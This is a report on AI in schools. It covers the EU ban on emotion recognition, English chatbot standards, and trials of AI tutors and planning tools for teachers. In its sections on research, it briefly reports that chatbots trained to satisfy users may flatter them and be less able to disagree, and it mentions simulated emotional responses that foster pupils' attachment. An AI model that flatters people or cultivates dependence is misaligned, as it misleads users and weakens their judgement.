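Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Lawmakers banned the practice mainly because the science is doubtful, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and because pupils and employees are in a weak position to object.

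The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban on inferring emotions to inferences from biometric data, which are data about a person's body or the way it moves. These include faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm but not written words, so software that judges emotion from text alone is outside the ban. The Article itself doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, and since its guidelines are not binding, a court could disagree.

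In the Commission's examples, software may detect that a student is smiling but may not conclude that she is happy. An exam system may track a student's eyes to see whether she is looking at forbidden notes, but not to see whether she is anxious. A school may not use emotion recognition to infer whether pupils are interested or paying attention. An adult may learn Spanish at home with an app that reads her emotions, but a school may not require its students to use the same app.

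The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified medical devices and help for autistic students, but not general wellbeing checks, and using a system to detect depression in a school remains illegal. The safety exception covers protecting life and health. Even when an exception applies, a school must show that the system is strictly necessary, limit how long it is used and how many people it covers, and ask whether a less intrusive method would work.

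The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether the ban covers moods as well as emotions, or systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as meeting transcription software that also infers speakers' emotions.

### One chatbot under both sets of rules

At 11.40 on a Sunday night, a pupil who has been stuck on her maths homework for an hour types that she is stupid and that no one will help her. Under the English standards, the chatbot should recognise the negative language, the sign of isolation and perhaps the late hour. It should avoid promising always to be there for her, direct her to people she can talk to and other sources of support, and alert the safeguarding lead if the signs are serious enough. But if she then reaches her hard time limit, the chatbot should also end the session and block her until a member of staff resets the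 limit. The Department does not say which rule takes priority, though cutting off a distressed child seems wrong.

The EU ban, as the Commission reads it, would not stop the company from selling the same software, because the chatbot works from typed words and the time of day. Data protection law would still apply.

The two sets of rules differ if the company adds a feature that infers frustration from the rhythm of a pupil's typing, so that the chatbot can offer a hint sooner. The English standards list "negative emotional cues in language or behaviour" among the signs to detect, so the company could present the feature as a way to comply. In the EU it would be illegal, as would using a webcam to detect boredom or inferring emotion from a shaky voice in a spoken version. A spoken version that only transcribed speech and analysed the words would probably fall outside the ban, although the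 Future of Privacy Forum's point about secondary functions leaves some doubt.

The company could argue that listening for a shaky voice protects pupils from suicide and so falls under the safety exception. This argument would probably fail because the software would listen to every pupil all the time. Scanning their words is also a less intrusive way to look for the same danger.

The legal distinction between inferring emotion from bodies and from words is only partly justified. Doubts about the science are a reason to treat text differently, because "I want to die" is far better evidence of distress than a frown. But the concern about power applies just as much to text. A pupil can't easily refuse software that her school requires, and what she types at midnight may reveal more about her than her face does. The law therefore bans a harmless hint based on typing speed but may allow a detailed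 record of her worries.

England's standards on human-like design are stricter than EU law, but they are only guidance. A chatbot that tells a pupil "I'm proud of you" breaks them. EU law prohibits exploiting children's age-related vulnerability only if this distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission gives simulated emotional responses that foster unhealthy attachment as an example and distinguishes them from legitimate efforts to keep users engaged. A single "I'm proud of you" from a maths chatbot would fall far short of the legal test.

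### What the studies show

Research on these harms is thin, especially for school pupils. Of the 52 causal studies of generative AI in education that Walker and colleagues had gathered by November 2026, 11 measured social or emotional outcomes. They describe two trials of AI for wellbeing or companionship:

- Chan and colleagues had 134 university students discuss personal social dilemmas by text every day for 14 days. Some talked to an AI companion that affirmed them, some to one that asked empathic questions, and some to one that offered general support. A control group wrote in a journal.
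- Cachia and colleagues gave American college students a wellbeing app for six weeks.

In the companion trial, all three AI groups became more confident in social situations. The affirming companion increased positive feelings the most, but the questioning one improved the widest range of social and emotional skills and reduced negative feelings the most. This suggests that the companion that cheers people up most is not always the most useful, although affirmation isn't the same as flattery. The app improved students' resilience and sense of connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

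None of the benefits that Walker and colleagues report is a measure of dependence, and two weeks is probably too short for much dependence to develop. They stress that both products were built for emotional support, so the trials are not evidence of how ordinary use of AI for schoolwork affects pupils.

Too much trust in AI makes sycophancy more dangerous. In a trial also included in the Stanford review, Islam and colleagues randomly assigned 42 American undergraduates to different ways of working with AI. Those who had to answer on their own before consulting it rated it as less credible than those who could use it freely. This gives some support to England's rule that pupils should attempt work first, although less trust is an improvement only where students had trusted the AI too much.

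Vu and colleagues tested whether students react to the tutor's behaviour or to what they believe the tutor is. Each of their 27 students, aged 18 or 19, had two text tutoring sessions of about 30 minutes on explaining Python code. The students thought one tutor was a person and the other an AI, but the same researcher answered in both sessions.

The students felt equally competent in both sessions. Their median rating of connection to the tutor was 19 out of 24 for the supposed human and 16 for the supposed AI. This difference was not significant after correcting for the four scales tested, so it could be due to chance, but the interviews also suggest that students felt less connected to the supposed AI. Eleven questioned whether an AI could really care about them, and one objected to its "haha" because it wasn't actually laughing. Others found its encouragement motivating, and five felt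 more pressure or anxiety with the supposed human. The researchers never checked whether students believed what they had been told about the tutor, and several students remarked that the supposed human sounded like an AI.

In some of the earlier experiments that Vu and colleagues review, people trusted feedback more when they thought it came from an AI, and in others, when they thought it came from a human. But people found identical messages less empathic and supportive when they believed that an AI had written them.

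These results partly conflict with Phillipson's worry that people trust human-like AI too much, since many of Vu's students discounted the AI's warmth. But those students were young adults who had chosen computing and spent half an hour with an unfamiliar tutor. A lonely 12-year-old who has used the same chatbot for six months could react quite differently. The experiment also doesn't show that a tutor needs a persona to be encouraging. Vu and colleagues advise against removing warmth from AI tutors, and one line from their tutor's script, "Nice work, you did that without help!", is encouraging without implying that the AI has feelings and would be compatible with the English rules.

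If pupils form deeper attachments, these may well be to products that schools don't choose. A Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. The British government has been considering restrictions on companion chatbots. According to the law firm CMS, critics object that a ban on chatbots with a mainly sexual or romantic purpose could miss general companion apps that foster dependence. The school standards don't cover those apps either.

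With so little evidence about pupils, a school has to weigh the drawbacks of each safeguard. Removing "I think" and the cartoon owl from a maths chatbot would do little harm, so the school can insist on both changes now. Summaries of 900 pupils' emotions would reduce privacy and take up staff time whether or not they worked. The school has good reason to refuse them until somebody shows that they identify pupils whom teachers would have missed.

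## What it means to support a teacher

A planning assistant can draft a worksheet in two minutes, saving 38 minutes for a maths teacher who would have spent 40 on it. Supporting her involves more than saving time, because she may also want to teach better, make sounder decisions about her pupils, and have a job she can still bear in ten years. A product can help with any one of these goals and make another worse.

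### Four kinds of help

Saving time is the easiest kind of support to define. The teacher spends fewer hours on a task and gets the same result. Improving teaching means pupils get better lessons, even if preparing them takes longer. Software that transcribes a lesson and counts the questions that invited more than a one-word answer could improve a teacher's questioning, but she has to find time to read its report.

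Professional judgement is the ability to decide well in cases that no rule settles, such as whether to reteach minus signs to the whole class or only to the eight pupils who got them wrong. A tool strengthens a teacher's judgement by showing her which eight pupils need help and leaving the decision to her. Her working conditions include hours, stress, class size, job security and how closely managers watch her.

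If the head teacher also starts receiving the question counts and raises them at appraisals, the software may still improve lessons, but the teacher is now under surveillance and will probably ask whatever kind of question it counts. The planning assistant can save her hours of work while leaving her fewer and fewer decisions about what she teaches.

Teachers report both relief and loss. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district that had encouraged staff to use MagicSchool AI, a platform for teachers. Two of them led teaching for high school pupils from diverse language backgrounds. One said AI had cut her stress "like 80 fold" because it gave her ideas when she was exhausted. The other asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?" All 22 had volunteered and most already used AI, so the interviews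 can't show how common either feeling is.

A workable definition is that a system supports teachers if it improves their work or working conditions and leaves professional judgement with them. Leaving judgement with teachers protects their agency, which is their real power to choose, adapt, overrule or refuse a system. Mutlu Cukurova of University College London, who wrote the chapter on agency in the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook*, describes teachers with agency as people who "act rather than are acted upon". In his account, a teacher with little agency might paste AI feedback into the learning platform unread, or ignore it because she doesn't trust it.

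If software plans better lessons than a teacher does, pupils might gain from her giving up that judgement, and a school could have a good reason to buy the software. But the reason would be better lessons, so the school shouldn't describe the purchase as support for the teacher.

### Replacement, augmentation and displacement

Cukurova sorts uses of AI in teaching into three modes. In replacement, AI does a task that a teacher would normally do, with little or no intervention from her. In complementarity, AI supplies something she lacks, such as a view of what all 30 pupils are typing, while she stays actively involved. In augmentation, she and the AI work back and forth until they do the task better than either could alone, and her competence grows. *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues, 2025) places the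 modes on two scales, automation and teacher control. Replacement is high on automation and low on control, complementarity is the reverse, and augmentation is high on both.

The modes describe how a teacher uses a product, so one product can serve all three. If she asks the planning assistant for a worksheet and prints it, that is replacement. If she asks for ten common mistakes pupils make with equations and builds a lesson around two of them, that is complementarity. It would be augmentation if the assistant responded that her second example brings in fractions too early, and she had to defend the example or change it.

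Augmentation of this kind seems to be rare. Cukurova and colleagues reviewed 103 studies of AI tools for teachers, about 40 of them on generative AI, and found none in which teacher and AI challenged each other as equals. They suspect this is partly because developers train chatbots to satisfy users, which may make the chatbots less able to disagree. Working together also doesn't guarantee a better result. Cukurova and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred experiments in other fields, in 58% of which people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better, did alone.

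Replacing a teacher's work with software is often harmless, as when the software adds up marks. It can also be the best option available when a school has no teacher for a subject such as physics, because there is no teacher's judgement to protect. The OECD cites an estimate that the world needs 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by 2030.

Replacement can cause displacement, which occurs when a teacher hands over a task and loses something that she or her pupils needed from her doing it. The teachers in Dangol and colleagues' study worried most about losing the intellectual and relational parts of their work. One social studies teacher, who already made training videos with an AI avatar, planned to have the avatar give lessons during absences, so that the substitute could "just push the play button". The absent teacher would get relief, but the substitute would no longer teach.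 A school that asks only the person who bought or chose the tool will miss this kind of displacement.

### What teachers ask for

Experts and officials wrote most of the frameworks on AI in education. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) instead reports teachers' own criteria. In June 2025 their Stanford team brought together 61 maths educators from 22 American states for two days. Fifty were classroom teachers, and the others were school or district leaders, specialists and consultants. The team chose them from more than 300 applicants for a mix of schools, roles and attitudes, although 74% still rated themselves at the unsceptical end of a five-point scale.

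On the first day, participants used a card game to talk about their values and heard a short explanation of how language models work. Small groups then tried ChatGPT on a problem from their own teaching, such as writing a word problem for pupils from Mexico, and listed what made its help good or bad. On the second day, each participant had ten minutes to draft a rubric, a set of criteria with a description of a poor tool and a good one for each, and then discussed and revised it. The team collected rubrics for 55 teachers, with 211 criteria in all, and sorted the criteria under 18 headings. Some of them were:

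| What teachers wanted from an AI tool | Teachers who listed it (of 55) |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and transparency | 27 |
| Accuracy | 26 |
| Accessibility for different learners | 26 |
| Awareness of the classroom context | 23 |
| Less time and effort | 20 |
| Pupils who still have to struggle productively | 20 |
| Teacher control | 8 |
| Guidance that improves teaching | 6 |
| Privacy | 1 |

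Saving time, the main promise in the planning assistant's brochure, ranks well below trust and accuracy. But the counts are a poor measure of importance. Demszky and colleagues think that privacy came last because teachers assumed their districts had already dealt with it, and that teacher control was implicit in many other criteria. Some criteria also conflict. A tool that lets a teacher refine a draft repeatedly takes more of her time than one that gives her a finished lesson.

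The team also classified the role each criterion gave to AI. An assistant carries out what the teacher has decided, while a coach tries to improve her teaching. Only six of the 211 criteria (3%) clearly described a coach. One teacher, for example, wanted a tool that pushes back when she proposes a bad idea. The true share may be a little higher, because the team left doubtful cases unmarked. Teachers who had just spent a day with ChatGPT may have found other roles hard to imagine, and they may prefer to learn from colleagues. Still, developers see little demand from teachers for the mode that Cukurova values most.

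One participant said that teachers who never do the work themselves "don't know how to be a judge of quality", which is one reason an assistant might not be enough. This worry is called deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. An experienced teacher who stops planning lessons may get rusty, while a new teacher who has never planned one has no planning skills to fall back on.

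The evidence that AI deskills teachers is still indirect. Cukurova's chapter relies on an experiment in which students who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain activity than those who wrote without one. The experiment did not study teachers or lesson planning. Better evidence would come from assessing the lesson plans teachers write without an AI assistant after a year of using one.

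Forgetting some skills does little harm, as with long division. A teacher can forget how to format a worksheet, but she must still be able to tell a clear explanation from a muddled one to check the assistant's work.

### An unread plan, a script and a bigger class

Suppose the planning assistant writes a teacher's 20 lessons each week, saving her five hours, and she teaches them without reading them first. One science and social studies teacher told Dangol and colleagues that doing this is "not okay". *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) cites research in which some teachers used AI plans unchanged, while others revised, questioned or rejected them, partly depending on experience.

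Teachers have always taught from textbooks they didn't write, but an author and an editor have checked a textbook, and other classes have probably found the confusing exercises. Nobody has exercised any judgement on the unread plan by the time the lesson starts, so the assistant fails the definition even though it saves the most time. If the teacher spent six minutes checking and adjusting each lesson, she would use two of the five hours and still save three. The school should compare those three hours with the price.

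Even that may be optimistic, since AI also creates work. One elementary teacher in the interviews described editing the same prompt "over and over" before giving up. In a study of 57 teachers in Sweden and Australia that Cukurova cites, generative AI often created new work that nobody else could see. John Roberts runs Oak National Academy, a publicly funded English provider of lesson materials and an AI lesson assistant. In *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026), he argues for starting from what helps teachers, not from what the technology can do.

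Software could tell a teacher what to explain, what to ask and when to move on. A first-year teacher might teach much better with it, because she doesn't yet know which questions expose misunderstandings. A colleague with 20 years' experience might see from the pupils' faces that they are lost and want to go back a step, but the script has already moved on. Cukurova warns that teachers who work under such scripts could come to resemble assembly line workers. The same software could help the first teacher and constrain the second, so a school can't judge whether it supports teachers by looking at the software alone.

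An optional script would suit both teachers better, especially if it gave the novice less to read as she improved, like scaffolding for a pupil. If the script never gets shorter, she may get very good at following it without understanding why its questions work. A head teacher may want everyone to follow the script so that all classes get lessons of similar quality, but this conflicts with teachers' discretion.

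In the last case, the planning assistant works properly. It saves each maths teacher five hours a week, so the school turns the six classes of 30 in each year group into five classes of 36. A teacher with five classes now has 180 pupils instead of 150. If each pupil needs ten minutes a week of marking, messages and meetings, the extra 30 pupils take up all five hours. She works as long as before and can give each pupil less attention in class.

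The school may have good reasons for the larger classes, such as a shortage of maths teachers or the need to pay for a counsellor, but the assistant has then helped its budget rather than its teachers. Cukurova notes that there is little evidence on how teachers use the time AI saves, and that politics and management influence this. An evaluation that measures only minutes saved per lesson would count the larger classes as a success.

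### A human in the loop

Most frameworks call for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can check, change or stop what an AI system does. In *Situated AI ethics*, Raffaghelli, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) compared seven countries, including Finland and South Korea, and found that teachers often have to act as moral gatekeepers for AI without the institutional support to do it. Whether a teacher can really oversee an AI system depends on their time, knowledge and authority.

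Time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the school makes the maths teacher approve every chatbot message before a pupil sees it. In a class of 30, if each pupil gets a reply every four minutes, she has to approve 450 messages an hour, or one every eight seconds. A 60-word reply takes about 15 seconds to read, so an hour's lesson would produce nearly two hours of reading, before she checked any algebra or helped anyone. She would have to click "approve" without reading, and if the chatbot taught a pupil something false, she would be on record as having approved it.

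A teacher could check a chatbot by reading a sample of its replies. If one reply in ten contains a mistake, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If one in a hundred does, the chance falls to about 18%. Sampling is a reasonable way to find a chatbot's common faults, but it is likely to miss a rare and serious one, such as a bad answer to a pupil in distress.

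Another option is software that summarises the conversations. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI, a platform whose maker employs four of the paper's nine authors. The 21 teachers could join pupils' conversations live or read summaries afterwards, and they made the final decisions on grades. The summaries reduced the work of oversight, but a teacher can't tell what a summary has left out unless she reads the conversation. Teachers were paid and asked to commit five to ten hours a week, and four of the 25 recruits dropped out at the start for lack of time. The team lists the strain of monitoring pupils' AI conversations at scale as a question for further research.

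Reviewers need subject knowledge because they can't correct mistakes they don't recognise. An eighth-grade maths teacher arrived at the Stanford summit thinking that AI could make up for missing expertise, and left believing that "you actually need to be more of an expert". In the experiments in other fields, a person and an AI working together were more likely to beat either one alone when the person was better than the AI. A non-specialist covering a maths class may add little as a checker, or even change right answers to wrong ones. She may still be useful in other ways, for example because she knows that a pupil's father has just died.

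Authority means that the teacher can overrule the system in practice. If she can accept an AI grade with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it, she will accept more grades when she is tired. Her employer's attitude also matters. One science teacher in Dangol and colleagues' interviews hesitated to use AI until the district promoted it, and then decided, "I won't get in trouble for using it". Teachers who want to refuse AI presumably need the same reassurance.

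A school can check whether a teacher's oversight works by slipping a few drafts with known mistakes into the review queue and counting how many the teacher catches. It can't rely on the approval rate, because a careful reviewer of a good system and a careless reviewer of a bad one could both approve 99% of drafts.

### Conditions for a supportive system

A company can build some of what teachers need into its product, such as drafts that they can edit and an easy way to reject a suggestion. The rest depends on the school's timetable, staffing and rules, so the company can't promise it in a brochure. For the planning assistant or the chatbot to count as support, all of these should be true:

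1. Teachers save time after subtracting the hours they spend on prompting, checking and reading reports, or their lessons improve enough that they accept the extra work.
2. The school agrees with its teachers in advance what will happen to the time saved, including whether classes may grow.
3. Teachers can change, overrule or stop using the system as easily as they can go along with it, and without a penalty.
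4. Whoever approves AI output has time to read it and knows the subject well enough to find mistakes. Where no one does, the school limits the AI to tasks in which a mistake would do little harm.
5. Teachers, especially new ones, still plan and mark enough by themselves to be able to judge what the AI produces.
6. Managers do not use data from the system to appraise teachers unless the teachers have agreed to it.
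7. Teachers help to choose the system and can have it withdrawn. The Teacher Task Force (2025), an international alliance that works on teacher policy, urges governments to involve teachers and their representatives in dialogue about AI, and a single school can do the same before it signs a contract.

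## What happened when teachers were given AI

Researchers have run far fewer trials of AI for teachers than of AI for pupils. By November 2026, Walker and colleagues had found 12 studies that could show the effects of AI tools for educators, compared with 42 for students' tools. Each of the main trials covers only part of what it means to support teachers. Some measured teachers' time but did not test their pupils, and others did the reverse, so two results that look contradictory may measure different things.

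### Planning lessons

The best evidence that AI saves teachers time comes from England. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week trial with 259 science teachers from 68 schools. The trial team randomly chose which schools' teachers would use ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, and asked the other teachers not to use generative AI for those lessons. In the second half of the trial, the ChatGPT teachers spent 56.2 minutes a week on this preparation and the others 81.5, a saving of about 25 minutes, or 31%. Experts compared samples of both groups' materials without knowing which group had made them, and found no evidence that the quality differed. The Education Endowment Foundation, one of the trial's funders, gives the time saving a high rating for security, meaning how far people can trust the result, in its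 summary, also titled *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*.

Most of the teachers used ChatGPT for only part of their timetable, so a teacher who planned every lesson with it might save more than 25 minutes. But if it cuts planning time by 31%, a teacher would need to start with 16 hours of planning a week to save the five hours assumed earlier for the planning assistant.

The teachers used ChatGPT sparingly, usually for one or two activities in a lesson, such as writing quiz questions. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) report in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that the share of lessons prepared with ChatGPT fell from 39% to 29% during the trial, while the time saved rose slightly, from 27% to 31%. They suggest that teachers quickly learned where it was worth using.

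The English trial measured time and the quality of materials but did not test pupils, and a worksheet that satisfies experts can still bore a class. Almost all the teachers were science specialists, with nine years' experience on average, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*. A new teacher, or a history teacher covering physics, might spend the 25 minutes saved on checking facts.

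Time saved on one task doesn't always shorten the working week. The English teachers typically used the time they saved for other planning and teaching tasks or to reduce their overall workload. Fesler and colleagues also describe a Brazilian trial from before ChatGPT, with about 19,000 pupils in 178 schools, in which software marked pupils' essays for a school year. Pupils' writing improved and teachers discussed more essays with them individually, but the teachers worked no fewer hours at home. The software supported better teaching, but it would have disappointed a school that bought it to reduce workload.

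*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026) reports the most worrying trial of AI for teachers, which measured effects on pupils. It involved 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, aged about 10 to 18, in a chain of private schools in Turkey. In spring 2025, randomly chosen teachers received a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and adapted to the national curriculum, while the other teachers carried on as usual. After about ten weeks, pupils whose teachers had the chatbot scored 0.11 standard deviations lower on intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake. They rated their courses as less enjoyable, interesting and important, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI.

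Average exam results did not change. Among pupils of lower-performing teachers, however, results fell by 0.129 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 45th, and confidence fell by 0.183 SD. Both figures come from *Efficient ≠ Good*, educational psychologist Paul Kirschner's essay on the full paper. Pupils of stronger teachers suffered no reliable harm and may have gained a little. Kirschner adds that the exams had a ceiling effect, with many pupils scoring close to full marks. This left little room to measure improvement and may have hidden some benefit in the strongest classes.

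About two thirds of the teachers' conversations with the chatbot were requests for materials, such as lecture notes, homework and exams. The median conversation had two messages from the teacher, so most teachers seem to have accepted the output with little revision. Alp Sungu says in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* that he suspects stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unchanged. He also thinks that teachers who rely on it lose their "personal voice", which makes lessons duller.

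These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials. They also identified lower-performing teachers by their pupils' earlier marks, so some may have been good teachers with difficult classes. In that case, the chatbot's harm would have depended on the pupils as much as on the teacher.

The trial doesn't compare teaching with AI to teaching without it either, because teachers in the control group could use any other AI. It shows what happened when a school chain supplied its own tool, which is close to what the school with the planning assistant is considering. Sungu thinks the comparison may understate the risks of relying heavily on AI materials.

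Sungu and colleagues see this as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of another but has different interests. The teacher saves time while the pupils get a duller lesson, and she may not notice. On average, teachers didn't change their minds about whether AI helps pupils learn, but those who had used it little before the trial became more optimistic and those who had used it a lot became more pessimistic. A school that surveys its staff a month after buying a planning assistant may therefore mostly measure the enthusiasm of new users.

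A planning tool that requires more input from the teacher might work better. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) describes an ongoing test of one such tool, ShaIA, with maths teachers in low-income areas of Bogotá. Before ShaIA writes a plan, the teacher describes her class, picks the 10 to 15 factors that matter most for her pupils from a list of 35, and chooses teaching strategies to address them. Teachers also get a kick-off course, three workshops, four visits to their school and three webinars.

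The first results are weak evidence, though they show gains in maths of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations (SD) about three months after the first tests. The researchers sorted 158 schools into blocks of similar schools and, within each block, randomly chose which to offer ShaIA, 70 schools in all. Fifteen of these declined, and eight schools from the control group got the tool instead. That left 90 schools in blocks where every school kept to its assignment. The early results come from 29 schools, which the team did not choose at random because it was short of time before the end of the school year. The estimate of 0.4 SD rests on eight schools, only two of which were in a block where every school kept to its assignment. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales call the results exploratory and planned a final round of tests for late 2026.

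### Help in the middle of a conversation

Tutor CoPilot is a button in an American online tutoring company's chat window that gives tutors advice while they work with a pupil. Suppose a ten-year-old writes that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖. If the tutor clicks the button, the software suggests three possible replies, such as a question about what the bottom numbers mean. She can send one, edit it, ask for another or ignore them all. The pupil never sees the tool. The developers recorded experienced teachers thinking aloud about how they would respond to mistakes, and used their reasoning to instruct a language model.

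Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, randomly gave the button to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12) over seven weeks. All the pupils were performing below grade level. Each session could end with an exit ticket, a short test that pupils had to pass before the next lesson. Pupils passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and in 62% of sessions with the other tutors. The difference was largest among the tutors the company had rated lowest, whose pupils passed 65% of the time with the tool and 56% without it. The best-rated tutors had a pass rate of about 65% without the tool. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

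The tutors' messages changed in ways that could explain the gain. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, while tutors without it were about 10% more likely to offer generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" Pupils didn't rate the two groups of tutors differently, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the improvement.

The tutors could also easily ignore the tool, and often did. Wang and colleagues estimate that pupils were 14 percentage points more likely to pass in sessions where the tutor used it. Together with the overall gain of 4 points, this implies tutors used it in fewer than a third of sessions.

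Pupils took the exit ticket during the same session, so the gain may not last. Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool by end-of-year maths scores, but pupils kept switching between tutors who had it and tutors who did not, so the researchers used the exit tickets instead. They found no significant improvement in the end-of-year scores. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would add 0.024 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

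No one tested whether the tutors had become better at responding to mistakes without the tool. The lower-rated tutors' gain is therefore a gain in assisted performance, like a pupil's better homework done with AI. The tool counts as support because it improved their teaching and let them choose their replies, but whether it also strengthened their judgement is unknown.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. Eedi runs a maths platform with human tutors, and LearnLM was a Google model adapted for teaching. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform gave them a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM drafted every message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

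| After a mistake, pupils got | Same question right on second try | First question on next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| A prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| A human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The supervised AI was clearly better than a hint. It led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on the next topic, but that lead is less certain because the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Google and Eedi also had a commercial interest in the result.

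The 17 tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with a tiny edit, such as deleting an emoji. They rarely intervened because of the maths. Of their edits, 44.3% changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to go, and 19.5% changed the tone. One tutor missed being able to greet a pupil she had already helped twice, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

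The team reports five factual errors, or 0.1% of the drafts. But the tutors found these errors by reviewing only the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count leaves out any mistake that a tutor approved. A teacher supervising a whole class would probably approve more mistakes.

Three of the five tutors the team interviewed said they had learned from supervising LearnLM, for example to ask a pupil how she reached her answer instead of diagnosing the mistake themselves. This is the closest any of these trials comes to support that makes teachers themselves more competent, though five interviews are weak evidence.

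### Drafted comments and progress reports

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei et al., 2026) reports a semester-long trial with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students on an American machine learning course. The teaching assistants had to grade each assignment but could choose whether to write comments. For some submissions, after they had read and graded the work, they received an AI-drafted comment that they could use, edit or ignore. When they received a draft, they were about 11 percentage points more likely to comment, and their comments were longer. Students found these comments about as useful as those written without AI.

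Assistants spent a similar amount of time per character with and without a draft, so the longer comments presumably took longer to write. With drafts, assistants did work they had often skipped, which is good for students but does not reduce anyone's workload.

A similar trial on an economics course did find a gain without extra work. Walker and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues gave 11 teaching assistants AI suggestions to adopt, edit or discard while marking 354 students' essays. The assistants gave nearly twice as much feedback, and better feedback, in the same time. Students who received it revised their essays more successfully, but did no better on a later test. This resembles the withdrawal tests, in which better work with AI often did not lead to better performance without it.

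Lim and colleagues tested AI progress summaries in a trial that is also in the Stanford review. The 874 American teachers in the trial received reports on their pupils' work from the learning platform ASSISTments, and some could also ask for an AI summary that listed common gaps, named pupils who needed help and suggested what to review. Over eight weeks, pupils of the teachers who could ask for summaries started and finished more assignments, but their scores did not improve. The software recorded no significant change in what those teachers did on the platform, though they may have acted on the summaries in class, which the software couldn't record.

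Fesler and colleagues review older tools of this kind, which also had mixed results. In a trial with 234 home tutors in South Korea, those who received weekly AI reports raised their pupils' achievement, though tutors overloaded with technology benefited less. American teachers who got automated feedback on their lessons asked 20% more questions that probed pupils' thinking, but their pupils did not talk or reason noticeably more.

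### When instructors design the AI

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design their own AI tools, whereas somebody else had designed the tool in all these earlier trials. Their trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and involved 42 instructors, 55 classes and 7,200 students in applied subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. Each instructor proposed a use of AI to suit their course, and it had to go beyond letting students use ChatGPT. The team grouped similar classes and randomly assigned instructors either to introduce their AI that term or to wait until they next taught the course.

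Most instructors combined several uses of AI, including guides that answered questions about the course at any hour, coaches that questioned students without giving away answers, and generators of practice problems. In one class, students had to turn the problems of a simulated factory owner into a mathematical model.

With only 15 to 20 newly randomised classes a term, random assignment could easily give one group better instructors or easier exams. Li and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much classes' marks changed instead of how high they were. Suppose a statistics class averaged 70 marks in earlier years and 75 with AI, while a control class went from 66 to 68. The first class rose by five marks and the second by two, so the estimated effect is three marks, or 0.25 standard deviations if one standard deviation is 12 marks.

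Comparing a class with its own past removes lasting differences between instructors. Subtracting the control group's change removes anything that affected everyone, such as the release of a better ChatGPT. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the AI, and random assignment makes that more believable. For all the classes together, the calculation is a regression:

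$$z_{nti} = \alpha_n + \gamma_t + \beta_0\,\text{AI}_{nt} + \beta_1\,\text{PriorAI}_{nt} + \epsilon_{nti}$$

Here $z_{nti}$ is the exam score of student $i$ in class $n$ and term $t$, measured in standard deviations. The usual level of that class is $\alpha_n$, and $\gamma_t$ is whatever raised or lowered scores in every class that term. $\text{AI}_{nt}$ is 1 in the first term that a class has the AI and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_0$ is the effect of introducing it. $\text{PriorAI}_{nt}$ is 1 in later terms, and $\epsilon_{nti}$ is everything else that affects the student's score. Classes that had to wait for the AI also count as AI classes once they adopt it.

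Li and colleagues estimated an effect on learning of 0.32 SD using individual students' scores and 0.26 SD using class averages. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Students took the exams in person, under supervision and without AI, so the scores reflect unassisted performance, which few trials of teachers' tools have measured.

The team had to leave out a third of the data. The trial had 67 class-terms, each one class in one term.

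| Reason for leaving it out of the learning analysis | Class-terms | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Students could have used AI in the exam | 10 | 869 |
| Major change to the curriculum or assessment | 6 | 972 |
| Change of instructor | 4 | 383 |
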